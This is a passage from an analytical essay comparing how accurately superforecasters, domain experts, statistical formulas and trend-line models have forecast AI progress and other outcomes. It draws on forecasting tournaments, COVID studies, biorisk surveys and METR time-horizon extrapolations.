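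Forecasts that experts express in words rather than probabilities are even harder to compare. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) asked readers to estimate the probabilities implied by 41 intelligence reports, then scored those estimates against the market. The average Brier score of the estimates ranged from 0.145 to 0.362, depending on the reader. Mandel found that readers whose own forecasts were more accurate also produced more accurate estimates from the reports, with a correlation of 0.98 across five readers. The scores may therefore reflect the readers' skill more than the analysts'. Scoring an AI researcher's essay by first turning it into a probability carries the same risk.

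Leech and Yagudin found few studies that compared skilled generalists with experts. In the study they considered best, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well. Only one study, an unpublished extension of a disease-forecasting project, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters were about 3% better. Hatch replied that most of the research they cited did not include superforecasters, and that the best results come from using both groups. His first point is fair, and it means that the size of any superforecaster advantage over experts remains unknown.

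### COVID-19 forecasts

During the pandemic, researchers could ask different groups the same numerical questions and learn the answers within weeks or months. For *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021), Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter surveyed 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public in April 2020. The experts' predictions for the end of the year were more accurate and better calibrated than the public's, including those of the quarter who did best on a numeracy test. But the experts still greatly underestimated how bad the pandemic would get. Weighting the groups by their accuracy in this survey would have favoured the experts, but the combined forecast would still have been much too low.

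*Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2022) compared weekly forecasts from 32 people, 17 of whom called themselves experts, with a combination of about five epidemic models. The score penalises wide ranges and outcomes that fall outside the range. On forecasts two weeks ahead, the crowd scored 11% better than the models on cases and 26% worse on deaths.

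Human forecasters adapted fastest when German cases stopped rising in November 2020, possibly because they knew about the new restrictions. Deaths follow from cases already reported, and a model can calculate the delay better than a person can guess it. The crowd was also badly overconfident. Its 90% ranges for cases contained the outcome only 55% of the time two weeks ahead and 38% of the time four weeks ahead. A typical crowd forecast combined only six people's predictions, so the exact margins are unreliable.

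In a follow-up, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2024), in *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*, separated experts from non-experts. Over 13 weeks in the summer of 2021, 90 people submitted forecasts, 21 of whom said they had worked in infectious disease modelling or a related field. Scores on absolute errors depend mostly on the weeks when numbers were highest, while scores on proportional errors treat the weeks more evenly. The table sets the score of everyone combined to 1 for forecasts two weeks ahead:

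| | Cases, proportional | Cases, absolute | Deaths, proportional | Deaths, absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone combined | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Experts only | 1.08 | 1.06 | 1.29 | 1.03 |
| Non-experts only | 1.14 | 1.07 | 1.06 | 1.14 |
| Combined models | 1.10 | 0.95 | 1.03 | 0.94 |

Experts did better than non-experts in three of the four columns, but the two groups combined did better than either alone in all four. Part of the benefit may come from having more people, since a typical week had about eight experts and eleven non-experts. Whether the crowd or the models did better depended on how the researchers measured errors. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* summarises the British study as showing that the models did better than human forecasters on deaths, which is true of absolute errors but not of proportional errors.

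These results are for pooled forecasts from volunteers rather than superforecasters. The participants could consult epidemic models, and the study's authors submitted 22% of the forecasts, so the human and model forecasts were not fully independent.

In the German and Polish study, a model that predicted deaths from reported cases scored 22% worse than the combined models on forecasts two weeks ahead. Adding it to them would nevertheless have improved their forecasts at every lead time. A source with a poor score can still improve a pool if its mistakes differ from those of the other sources.

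### Formulas against human judges

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies to see whether professionals predict better by thinking about each case or by applying a formula. Most of the studies were of clinical psychologists, and the outcomes included success at college and reoffending. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, but predicted more accurately in almost every study.

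Grove and Meehl's 1996 paper, *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, covered 136 studies comparing human judgment with formulas. Formulas did better in 64, human judges did better in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 64. In a full meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, and humans did substantially better in 6% to 16%. Giving clinicians an interview with the person made them do worse relative to the formulas.

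One reason is that a formula always gives the same answer for the same inputs, while a person often does not. In a 1970 study, Lewis Goldberg fitted a simple equation to each of 29 clinicians' decisions about whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, which they had based on personality test scores. On new cases, the equations were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), consider random variation in human judgment the only plausible explanation.

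A little algebra shows why removing that variation helps. Suppose a judge's forecast is *m* + *e*, where *m* is what the judge would say on average about this case and *e* is random variation from day to day. If *e* averages zero and has nothing to do with the outcome *o*, then

expected Brier score = E(*m* − *o*)² + Var(*e*)

If forecasts typically vary by ten percentage points, the second term, noise, adds 0.01 to the score. An equation that copies the judge removes this noise but also loses any insight that doesn't fit into the equation. In Goldberg's study, removing the noise evidently improved accuracy more than losing the insight reduced it.

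Meehl's evidence is largely about individual professionals. Averaging many people's judgments removes much of the same noise that a formula does, so a formula should have a smaller advantage over the median of 50 experts than over one of them. Skilled forecasters may even outperform simple statistical models, and Leech and Yagudin are 95% confident that these forecasters do.

Formulas also benefit from repeated cases and fixed inputs. A parole board can record the same facts about thousands of prisoners, so it's possible to measure how strongly each fact predicts reoffending, and the next prisoner will be much like the earlier ones. A forecast of next quarter's score on an established benchmark has some of these advantages. AGI has no earlier cases, and anyone modeling it has to choose the inputs by judgment. The success of formulas in medicine and criminal justice is therefore weak support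 for any particular compute model's AGI date.

Meehl allowed one clear exception. If a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but you learn that he has just broken his leg, you should ignore the formula. The fact is certain, it almost settles the question, and it is too rare to have appeared in the data behind the formula.

The broken-leg exception is easy to abuse. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989) concluded that clinicians who are free to override a formula find too many exceptions. For AI, the exception applies to a trend line that predicts a score of 110% on a test with a maximum of 100%, and to a time-horizon forecast that depends on measurements beyond the range of METR's tasks. It does not apply to a feeling that progress can't continue this fast, because people could have had the same feeling throughout the period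 when the trend held. That feeling may still be right, but it belongs in the human forecasts, where people can score it.

### When to trust expert intuition

Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors in judgment, while Klein had studied how firefighters and nurses make good decisions under pressure. In a joint paper, they agreed that people can develop reliable intuition only if the environment contains regular clues to what will happen and they have enough practice and feedback to learn those clues.

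Nurses in newborn intensive care meet both conditions. Some could recognise a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, although at first they could not explain how. Stock pickers don't meet both conditions, because any useful public clue will already have changed the price. Long-range political forecasters have a similar problem, and Kahneman and Klein think their task is impossible.

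Skill at one task may also not carry over to another in the same profession. Weather forecasters are better at predicting temperature and rain than hail. A 1992 review by James Shanteau found real expertise among astronomers, chess masters and test pilots, but poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts. He thought predictability and feedback helped, as did judging something that stays the same. People's confidence is a poor guide to their skill, since they feel sure whenever their information fits together, even if it is weak.

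Forecasts of benchmark results now come reasonably close to meeting the conditions. New models come out often, so forecasters can check their predictions within months and try again. METR's doubling trend is also regular enough for a person to learn or a formula to extrapolate.

But the process behind the results keeps changing. Developers adopt new training methods, spend more on computing power and target popular tests, and evaluators replace the tests that models have mastered. A clue that helped predict results for one generation of models may fail for the next. Predicting AI is more like Shanteau's difficult professions than like astronomy, because its subject changes.

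Forecasts of when AGI will arrive fail the feedback condition altogether, for superforecasters as well as experts. An AI researcher who has seen hundreds of experiments may have excellent intuition about whether the next one will work, but no practice at predicting what the whole field will achieve in ten years. A manager at an AI company who predicts that the next model will pass a test can also assign more people to making it pass, so the manager's record partly measures control over the outcome. That record is still useful for judging the manager's forecasts about the company's next product, but much less useful for judging forecasts about things the company doesn't control.

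Kahneman and Klein wrote about intuition, but experts can also calculate. An engineer who calculates a forecast from data should get credit for the method as well as for experience, and anyone can check the calculation.

### A starting position

For a measurable result due within about a year, a reasonable starting point is to give equal weight to the median superforecaster, the median domain expert and a simple formula fitted to past data. The epidemic studies support including all three. The studies of formulas would justify giving the formula more weight if AI had the stable, repeated cases on which formulas have done best. An individual superforecaster or professor should get less weight than a group. For a distant event such as AGI, equal weights are only a default, since none of these records shows which source is most accurate over decades.

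The dispute about intelligence analysts has little effect on the combined forecast. In the earlier example, with superforecasters at 25%, experts at 5% and a trend line at 60%, equal weights gave 30%. Giving superforecasters 30% more weight than experts, while keeping the trend line at one third, raises the result only to 31%. Removing the trend line and averaging the two human groups lowers the forecast from 30% to 15%. In a disagreement like this one, how far to trust the trend line therefore matters much more than which group of people is better.

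## How superforecasters and experts have done on AI progress

The most direct comparison of superforecasters and domain experts on AI is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. In it, 89 superforecasters and 80 domain experts forecast threats to humanity from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them online in groups, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts. Each superforecaster group then merged with an expert group to debate again and submit new forecasts. The organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030.

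### Results on all 38 questions

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate on the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* puts the gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants at 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The questions could at least reveal a large difference in skill, since a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile.

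Individual superforecasters and experts were no more accurate than a rule that predicts no change or a trend line. The institute thinks this is partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule must have done badly on AI benchmarks, where scores rose a great deal, so its good overall record doesn't justify using it there.

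Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups. Using a median therefore mattered far more than which group it came from. There was only weak evidence that even the medians beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that they beat the trend line.

### The AI questions

Four of the outcomes concerned AI. Three were scores on benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened:

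| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Each time, both experts and superforecasters gave less than a 50% chance to AI doing at least as well as it did, and superforecasters gave the lower chance. A group whose median forecast was exactly right would have given 50%.

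If each outcome is treated as a yes-or-no question that resolved yes, the experts' probability divided by the superforecasters' measures how strongly that outcome favours the experts. The four ratios are 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7, and their product is about 65. Someone who began with no opinion about which group's forecasts were better would now favour the experts' by about 65 to 1.

That calculation assumes four independent outcomes, and these were nowhere near independent. Language models improved faster than people expected, and this one surprise raised all four results. If the four really amount to a single observation, the odds are closer to a typical ratio, which is about 3 to 1. The truth lies somewhere between 3 and 65, probably much nearer to 3. (Even this is rough, because the benchmark thresholds come from the results themselves, which favours whoever expected the higher scores.)

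Another reason for caution is that superforecasters and experts were both too optimistic on two questions about green technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

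In all these cases the experts expected more technological progress than the superforecasters did. This made the experts more accurate on AI and less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. The AI experts may have known something the superforecasters did not. Or people who choose to work on a technology may tend to be optimistic about it, and the AI experts may have been lucky that theirs advanced quickly. The resolved questions fit both explanations.

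The institute also found that the correlations between people's accuracy on the short-run questions and their views about long-run risk were all close to zero. A good record of forecasting benchmark scores is therefore not yet a reason to prefer someone's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100.

### What the superforecasters missed

*AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports on an earlier contest that helps explain the superforecasters' low numbers. In August 2021, Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts on the platform Hypermind of the best scores AI would reach on four benchmarks by each June from 2022 to 2025. In the summer of 2022, the best score on MATH was 50.3%, whereas forecasters had predicted 12.7%.

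Most of that jump came from one system, Google's Minerva, which raised the record from 7% to 50%. The news came out while participants in the 2022 tournament were submitting their first forecasts. In these, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best score in 2024 would be above 55%. The AI experts' early forecasts were much higher, and Steinhardt suggests they may have heard about Minerva in time. If so, part of the experts' early advantage came from following the news, which superforecasters can also do.

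The superforecasters raised their forecasts later in the tournament but still ended up below the experts. Steinhardt compared both groups' final forecasts for 2024 with what Metaculus users expected a year later. The Metaculus users gave a 25% chance that the MATH score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 15% chance that it would exceed the experts'. For MMLU, the chances were 50% and 30%. A score should exceed the 95th percentile only 5% of the time. Both groups' ranges were too narrow, and the superforecasters' were also too low.

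By June 2023 the best MATH score was 69.6%. Steinhardt had also made personal forecasts, and the results fell at their 41st percentile on MATH and their 66th on MMLU, which is about as much evidence of good calibration as two questions can give. Metaculus and Steinhardt tied for first in the overall ranking, followed by the tournament's AI experts, its superforecasters and then the Hypermind forecasters. The tournament hadn't asked about 2023, so the middle of this ranking relied on the Metaculus forecast rather than on outcomes. The AI experts also did better than the superforecasters on the benchmarks that resolved later.

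Hypermind may have come last partly because of its website. A forecaster who took part in both contests recalled that an earlier version limited how wide a forecast could be. It also displayed the current score, which may have kept uninformed forecasters close to it. Hypermind's MMLU forecast is harder to excuse, because the median for 2023 was 72.5% when Steinhardt had estimated that combining two existing models would already give 74.2%.

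Sarma and colleagues conclude from the contest that machine learning researchers improved their calibration by the second year while superforecasters kept underestimating progress. The claim about researchers is doubtful, because nobody had collected formal forecasts from them in the first year. Steinhardt was relying on hallway conversations, in which experts had seemed to underestimate progress even more than the paid forecasters. In the second year, experts wrote down numbers and had a small financial incentive to get them right. Experts have done well only when they gave considered probability distributions, which are a different source from their casual remarks.

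### The LEAP panel

The institute has asked both kinds of forecaster many more AI questions since June 2025 through LEAP, its recurring survey. The 339 experts are 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry and 68 economists. Only 20 work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so the median expert forecast is not a guide to what people inside the leading companies think. About 60 superforecasters answer the same questions.

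The panel's superforecasters appear to put in more effort than its experts. Murphy and colleagues find that 47% of the superforecasters' written explanations are longer than 100 words, compared with 25% of the experts'. They also find no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. In the first three rounds, superforecasters and experts were statistically indistinguishable on 69% of the forecasts where one answer clearly implied more AI progress. Superforecasters expected less progress on 26% and more on 4%.

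Most of the panel's questions are still open, but AI has already passed some of the panel's forecasts for 2030. FrontierMath is a set of problems that might each take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75% on it by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives the scores as 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% in September 2026. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025 and expected faster progress than most, had forecast 32% for the end of 2026.

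The forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, failed even sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports on a survey that closed on 20 December 2025. The median expert expected a best score of 14% on the hard problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, and the institute says the question can no longer resolve below that.

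A reader of the institute's post objected that this exaggerates the progress. The set contained only 15 hard problems. Before GPT-5.2, the four best models had solved one each, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, which raised the record from 7% to 33%, but the number of problems that at least one model could solve rose only from three to about five.

The objection is a good reason to doubt what the score shows about capability, because a score of five out of 15 has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. But it doesn't justify the forecast, because the question was about the best model's score. A score of 14% amounts to solving two problems, and forecasters knew, or could have found out, that a few lucky answers would take a model well past that. Todd gives an even higher score of 53% for the end of 2025, perhaps from another set of problems.

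Todd also points out that many people probably made the mistake of expecting low benchmark scores to keep rising by the same number of points each year. Such forecasts will be much too low, because near the bottom of a benchmark's scale, a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

### Solving a Millennium Prize problem

In August and September 2025, LEAP's panel gave probabilities that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes in 2000. The median expert gave 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. LEAP describes the superforecasters' and the public's forecasts as largely similar, so 10% by 2027 roughly represents all three groups.

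In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by AI agents, that solves the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven, as Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?* Counting the proof as a yes gives these scores for the 2027 question:

| Forecaster | Probability by 2027 | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert at the 25th percentile | 3% | 0.94 | −3.51 |
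| Todd | 7% | 0.86 | −2.66 |
| Median expert | 10% | 0.81 | −2.30 |
| Expert at the 75th percentile | 20% | 0.64 | −1.61 |
| Expert at the 90th percentile | 44.5% | 0.31 | −0.81 |

Nearly all the forecasters did badly, and the superforecasters did about as badly as the experts. The experts differed from one another far more than the groups did.

In their written explanations, many of the sceptics based their low forecasts on the fact that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. At that rate, the chance of another solution between September 2025 and the end of 2027 is about 9%, even assuming that AI would have a part in it. The median forecast of 10% is barely above this base rate, so it includes almost no allowance for AI getting better at mathematics.

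Other sceptics lost points by misjudging the resolution rule, whatever they thought of AI. The panel's question was about solving the problem, but these forecasters thought the early dates were almost impossible because the prize's rules require at least two years between publication and an award. If the question had required the award, a forecast of 10% would end up with an excellent Brier score of 0.01.

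Another group of experts did much worse. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences, the median date for AI solving an unsolved problem of this kind was about 2054, according to Todd. LEAP's experts gave a 20% chance for 2030 and 60% for 2040, which puts even odds at about 2037. The LEAP question was easier, because help from AI counted, and the panel answered eight months later. Still, 17 years is a big difference, and on this question superforecasters on a mixed panel were a better guide than a large sample of AI researchers, the people with the most direct knowledge of the field.

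### Biology tests and biology labs

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters. Most people in both groups expected that AI would first match the best of five teams of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments after 2030. The researchers then ran the test with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached that level by April 2025.

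The error also affected the forecasts of risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert gave a 0.3% chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, but 1.5% if AI could match the virologists. The superforecasters' answers were similar. The experts gave the 0.3% figure when they thought AI was probably years from matching the virologists. Once it had done so, their own answers implied a risk up to five times as high.

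A later study went the other way. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to carry out laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It assigned them at random to work with the internet alone or with the internet and AI models from mid-2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many novices would complete all three core tasks:

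| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between the virologists' and the superforecasters'. Every group expected AI to help, but it made no significant difference. Each condition had about 76 people, so the results correspond to five successes without AI and four with it.

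Superforecasters were more accurate than experts overall and made up ten of the 15 most accurate forecasters. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, although Parry and colleagues found the same order in more than 75% of resampled versions of the data. The table also shows that the virologists' main mistake was overestimating how many novices would succeed without AI. They predicted 30%, perhaps because people who have worked in a lab for years forget how hard it is to begin. Their median forecasts with and without AI were ten points apart, and the superforecasters' were eight points apart, so the two groups were about equally wrong about how much AI would help.

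Together, the biology studies suggest that forecasters err differently on questions about tests than on questions about work in the physical world. In 2025, forecasters badly underestimated how well AI would do on a written virology test and overestimated how much it would help a beginner with laboratory work. The tournament's results on benchmarks and green technology show the same pattern, as do older forecasts to some extent. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed 32 milestones that 352 AI researchers had forecast in 2016 and concluded that they had got the overall pace "just right", although language abilities had come sooner than expected and games and robotics had come later.

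A few disputed judgments about whether AI has reached a milestone could change which group looks more accurate. Commenters on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey* disagreed about whether AI could translate as well as a bilingual person, and whether it had won at the video game StarCraft, where the best system beat 99.8% of human players but not the champions.

### Forecasts one year ahead

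People who follow AI closely have done better over shorter periods. For the 2025 survey by AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments, 421 people predicted where a set of indicators would stand at the end of that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes them as mostly junior. About 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years of it or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They are best classed as domain experts with an unusually strong belief in fast progress. These were their median forecasts:

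| Indicator | At the time of the survey | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
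| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The first, second and fifth rows use scores that OpenAI's o3 model or an updated result had just raised, and some forecasters had answered before seeing them. Even so, the benchmark forecasts were impressive. Two were almost exact, one was too high and two were too low, without the consistent lean of the 2022 tournament. These forecasters were predicting only one year ahead, compared with two or three in the tournament, and had also seen the rapid progress of 2023 and 2024.

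They did worse on everything else. Revenue was nearly double their forecast. According to Epoch AI, the survey's starting figure was out of date, but people who expected revenue to grow two to three times a year would have guessed too low even with the correct one. Respondents also gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk level for cybersecurity, 30% for biological and similar weapons, and 65% for model autonomy. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time.

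People who expected human-level AI by 2030 made higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but they were not more accurate. Those who expected it later did slightly better, by a margin that could be chance. One reason is that people can agree about next year's scores and still disagree about what those scores mean. The date by which a forecaster expects human-level AI is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of their short-range forecasts, just as accuracy in the tournament was a poor guide to beliefs about long-run risk.

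The survey had no separate group of superforecasters. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third, and Peter Wildeford, a Metaculus Pro who also works on AI policy, came 14th. Both know the subject and have practised forecasting, which hints that the combination is valuable.

### Company leaders

Todd compared several groups' forecasts with what happened over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks a reader would have done pretty well by expecting whatever the leaders said would happen in six months to happen in six to 18 months.

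This ranking supports the view that experts beat superforecasters, but it is informal, because Todd compared forecasts with outcomes without scoring each group. Most of the examples are also benchmarks and company revenue, where growth was fastest. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd agrees that most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on employment or economic output by now. Cautious forecasters would have done better in a comparison with more questions about such effects.

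*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) checks predictions literally and marks three well-known ones by company leaders for 2025 as missed. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk said it would be smarter than any human, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said AI agents would join the workforce. The site deliberately picks the loudest predictions and had settled only five by August 2026, so its hit rate is not a fair estimate of how often leaders are right.

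Marking a forecast as "missed" also treats a delay of a few months like a delay of decades. The technologist Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, a forecast that *2025 in AI predictions* marks as false. AI solved one nine months after the deadline. The AI researchers whose median was 2054 were off by 28 years, but on a question about 2025 they would have looked far more accurate than McLau. Comparing people who disagree about dates therefore requires scoring them at several deadlines.

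One prediction by a company leader can be checked more precisely. In January 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium Prize problem, later revealed to be Navier–Stokes, perhaps within a year to a year and a half. According to LEAP, panellists with high forecasts treated this as strong evidence, while those with low forecasts mostly ignored it or dismissed what companies say. AI solved the problem 20 months after his remark, though the solution came from OpenAI. Hassabis had been right about the problem and roughly right about the date, and most of the panel had given his remark too little weight.

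Todd's rule of thumb resembles the record of another group of optimists. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their own scenario of very fast progress with events and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July 2026 their preliminary estimate was 75%. At that pace, something the scenario placed 12 months ahead takes 16 months. They overestimated the pace of progress, but by less than many other forecasters underestimated it. However, they were grading themselves and chose which measures to combine. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have raised their first estimate from 65% to 75%.

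This kind of correction works only while the bias stays about the same size, and company leaders have an incentive to make bolder claims if listeners start discounting what they say.

### Whether experts beat superforecasters on AI

Experts predicted the benchmark results of 2022 to 2025 better than superforecasters did, but superforecasters expected faster progress on one question in LEAP's survey of February 2026. It asked when AI would beat superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Although these systems had not been shown to beat superforecasters,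 all three medians now look late, with the superforecasters' median the closest.

According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, several superforecasters had predicted an early date because they thought the test's design favoured AI. The human scores date from a single round in 2024, while researchers enter many AI systems every two weeks, so one of them might beat the human scores by luck. These superforecasters expected AI to pass the test early but did not necessarily expect it to become a better forecaster. That is good forecasting, because the question was about the test. It is also what one would expect from domain experts, which superforecasters are on questions about forecasting tournaments.

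Superforecasters have also expected faster progress than experts on other subjects. In LEAP's 2025 survey on science, the median superforecaster expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 45% of sales of recently approved drugs in 2040, while the median expert expected 25%. In spring 2026, superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years earlier than experts did. These questions are still open, so the forecasts don't show that superforecasters are now more accurate. But a rule that adjusts their forecasts by a year or two because they expect progress to be too slow would be out of date, and a correction based on their 2022 forecasts could now push a combined forecast in the wrong direction.

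To settle which group is more accurate, researchers need many more resolved questions on which the groups gave different answers. Sarma and colleagues propose frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with separate records for machine learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. LEAP already collects most of the data this would require. The questions should cover areas such as robotics, drug trials and firms' use of AI, so that they don't all depend on the same improvement in language models. Otherwise, another 50 benchmarks might add little evidence beyond the first four.

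The 2022 tournament will provide one more comparison in 2030, when the institute resolves a question about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom says AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes will favour the experts' forecast by 9 to 1, while a no will favour the superforecasters' by only 1.09 to 1, because both groups thought a no was very likely.

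## How trend lines and compute models have done on AI progress

In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than a simple trend line. A trend line's accuracy in forecasting AI depends heavily on the choices of the person drawing it. Compute models are trend lines with more parts, and they depend on such choices even more.

### How to make a trend forecast

The forecaster first needs a measure of progress. Most benchmarks have a maximum score, and Sarma and colleagues point out that AI systems often approach the maximum on leading benchmarks within two years of their release. *interpreting the metr time horizons post* argues that ordinary benchmarks therefore can't forecast the AI of 2035, because nobody has yet written hard enough tests. METR's task time horizon in principle has no maximum.

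Forecasters next choose a window, the span of past data to fit. A long window gives a steadier trend line, while a short one picks up recent changes sooner but can let a few unusual models skew the line. They usually include only models that set a record when they came out, since the question is normally about the best AI available.

The curve depends on the measure. Scores with a maximum call for an S-curve, which is slow near the bottom, fastest in the middle and slow again near the top:

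score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*a* + *bt*))

Here *t* is time, and the fit finds *a* and *b*. A measure with no maximum usually gets an exponential:

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀ × 2^(*m*/*d*)

where *h*₀ is the value now, *m* is the number of months ahead and *d* is the doubling time in months. METR rejects an S-curve for the time horizon because growth has shown no sign of slowing. An S-curve looks like an exponential at the start, so with only that part to go on, small differences in the data lead to wildly different ceilings.

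Continuing the curve is then arithmetic, and the last step is to attach an error range. An error in *h*₀ multiplies every forecast by the same factor, however far ahead it looks. An error in *d* grows. If the true doubling time is *d′*, the forecast is off by *m*(1/*d′* − 1/*d*) doublings, so twice the lead time means twice as many missing or surplus doublings. For models released since 2023, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 131 days, with a confidence interval from 107 to 161. This is how much the horizon would grow at each rate:

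| Lead time | Doubling every 161 days | Every 131 days | Every 107 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.2 times | 2.6 times | 3.3 times |
| 1 year | 4.8 times | 6.9 times | 10.6 times |
| 2 years | 23 times | 48 times | 113 times |
| 3 years | 112 times | 331 times | 1,204 times |

The fast and slow forecasts differ by a factor of about two after one year and nearly eleven after three. The date at which a given level is reached depends less on the growth rate. The time needed to reach a level *H* is *d* × log₂(*H*/*h*₀), where *d* is the doubling time and *h*₀ is the starting level, so a tenfold rise takes about 12 months at the fast rate and 18 at the slow one. Both calculations assume that the trend continues, and the error range doesn't account for the chance that it won't.

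### An S-curve for FrontierMath

On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the best score rose from about 24% at the start of 2025 to 40.7% at the end. Converting each score *s* to log-odds, ln(*s* ÷ (1 − *s*)), turns an S-curve into a straight line, which can be extended by hand. The log-odds rose from −1.15 to −0.38, or about 0.78 in a year. Nine more months at that rate would add 0.58, bringing the log-odds to 0.2 and the score to 55%.

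The best score in September 2026 was actually 94%. In log-odds, AI had improved more than five times as fast as the curve implied.

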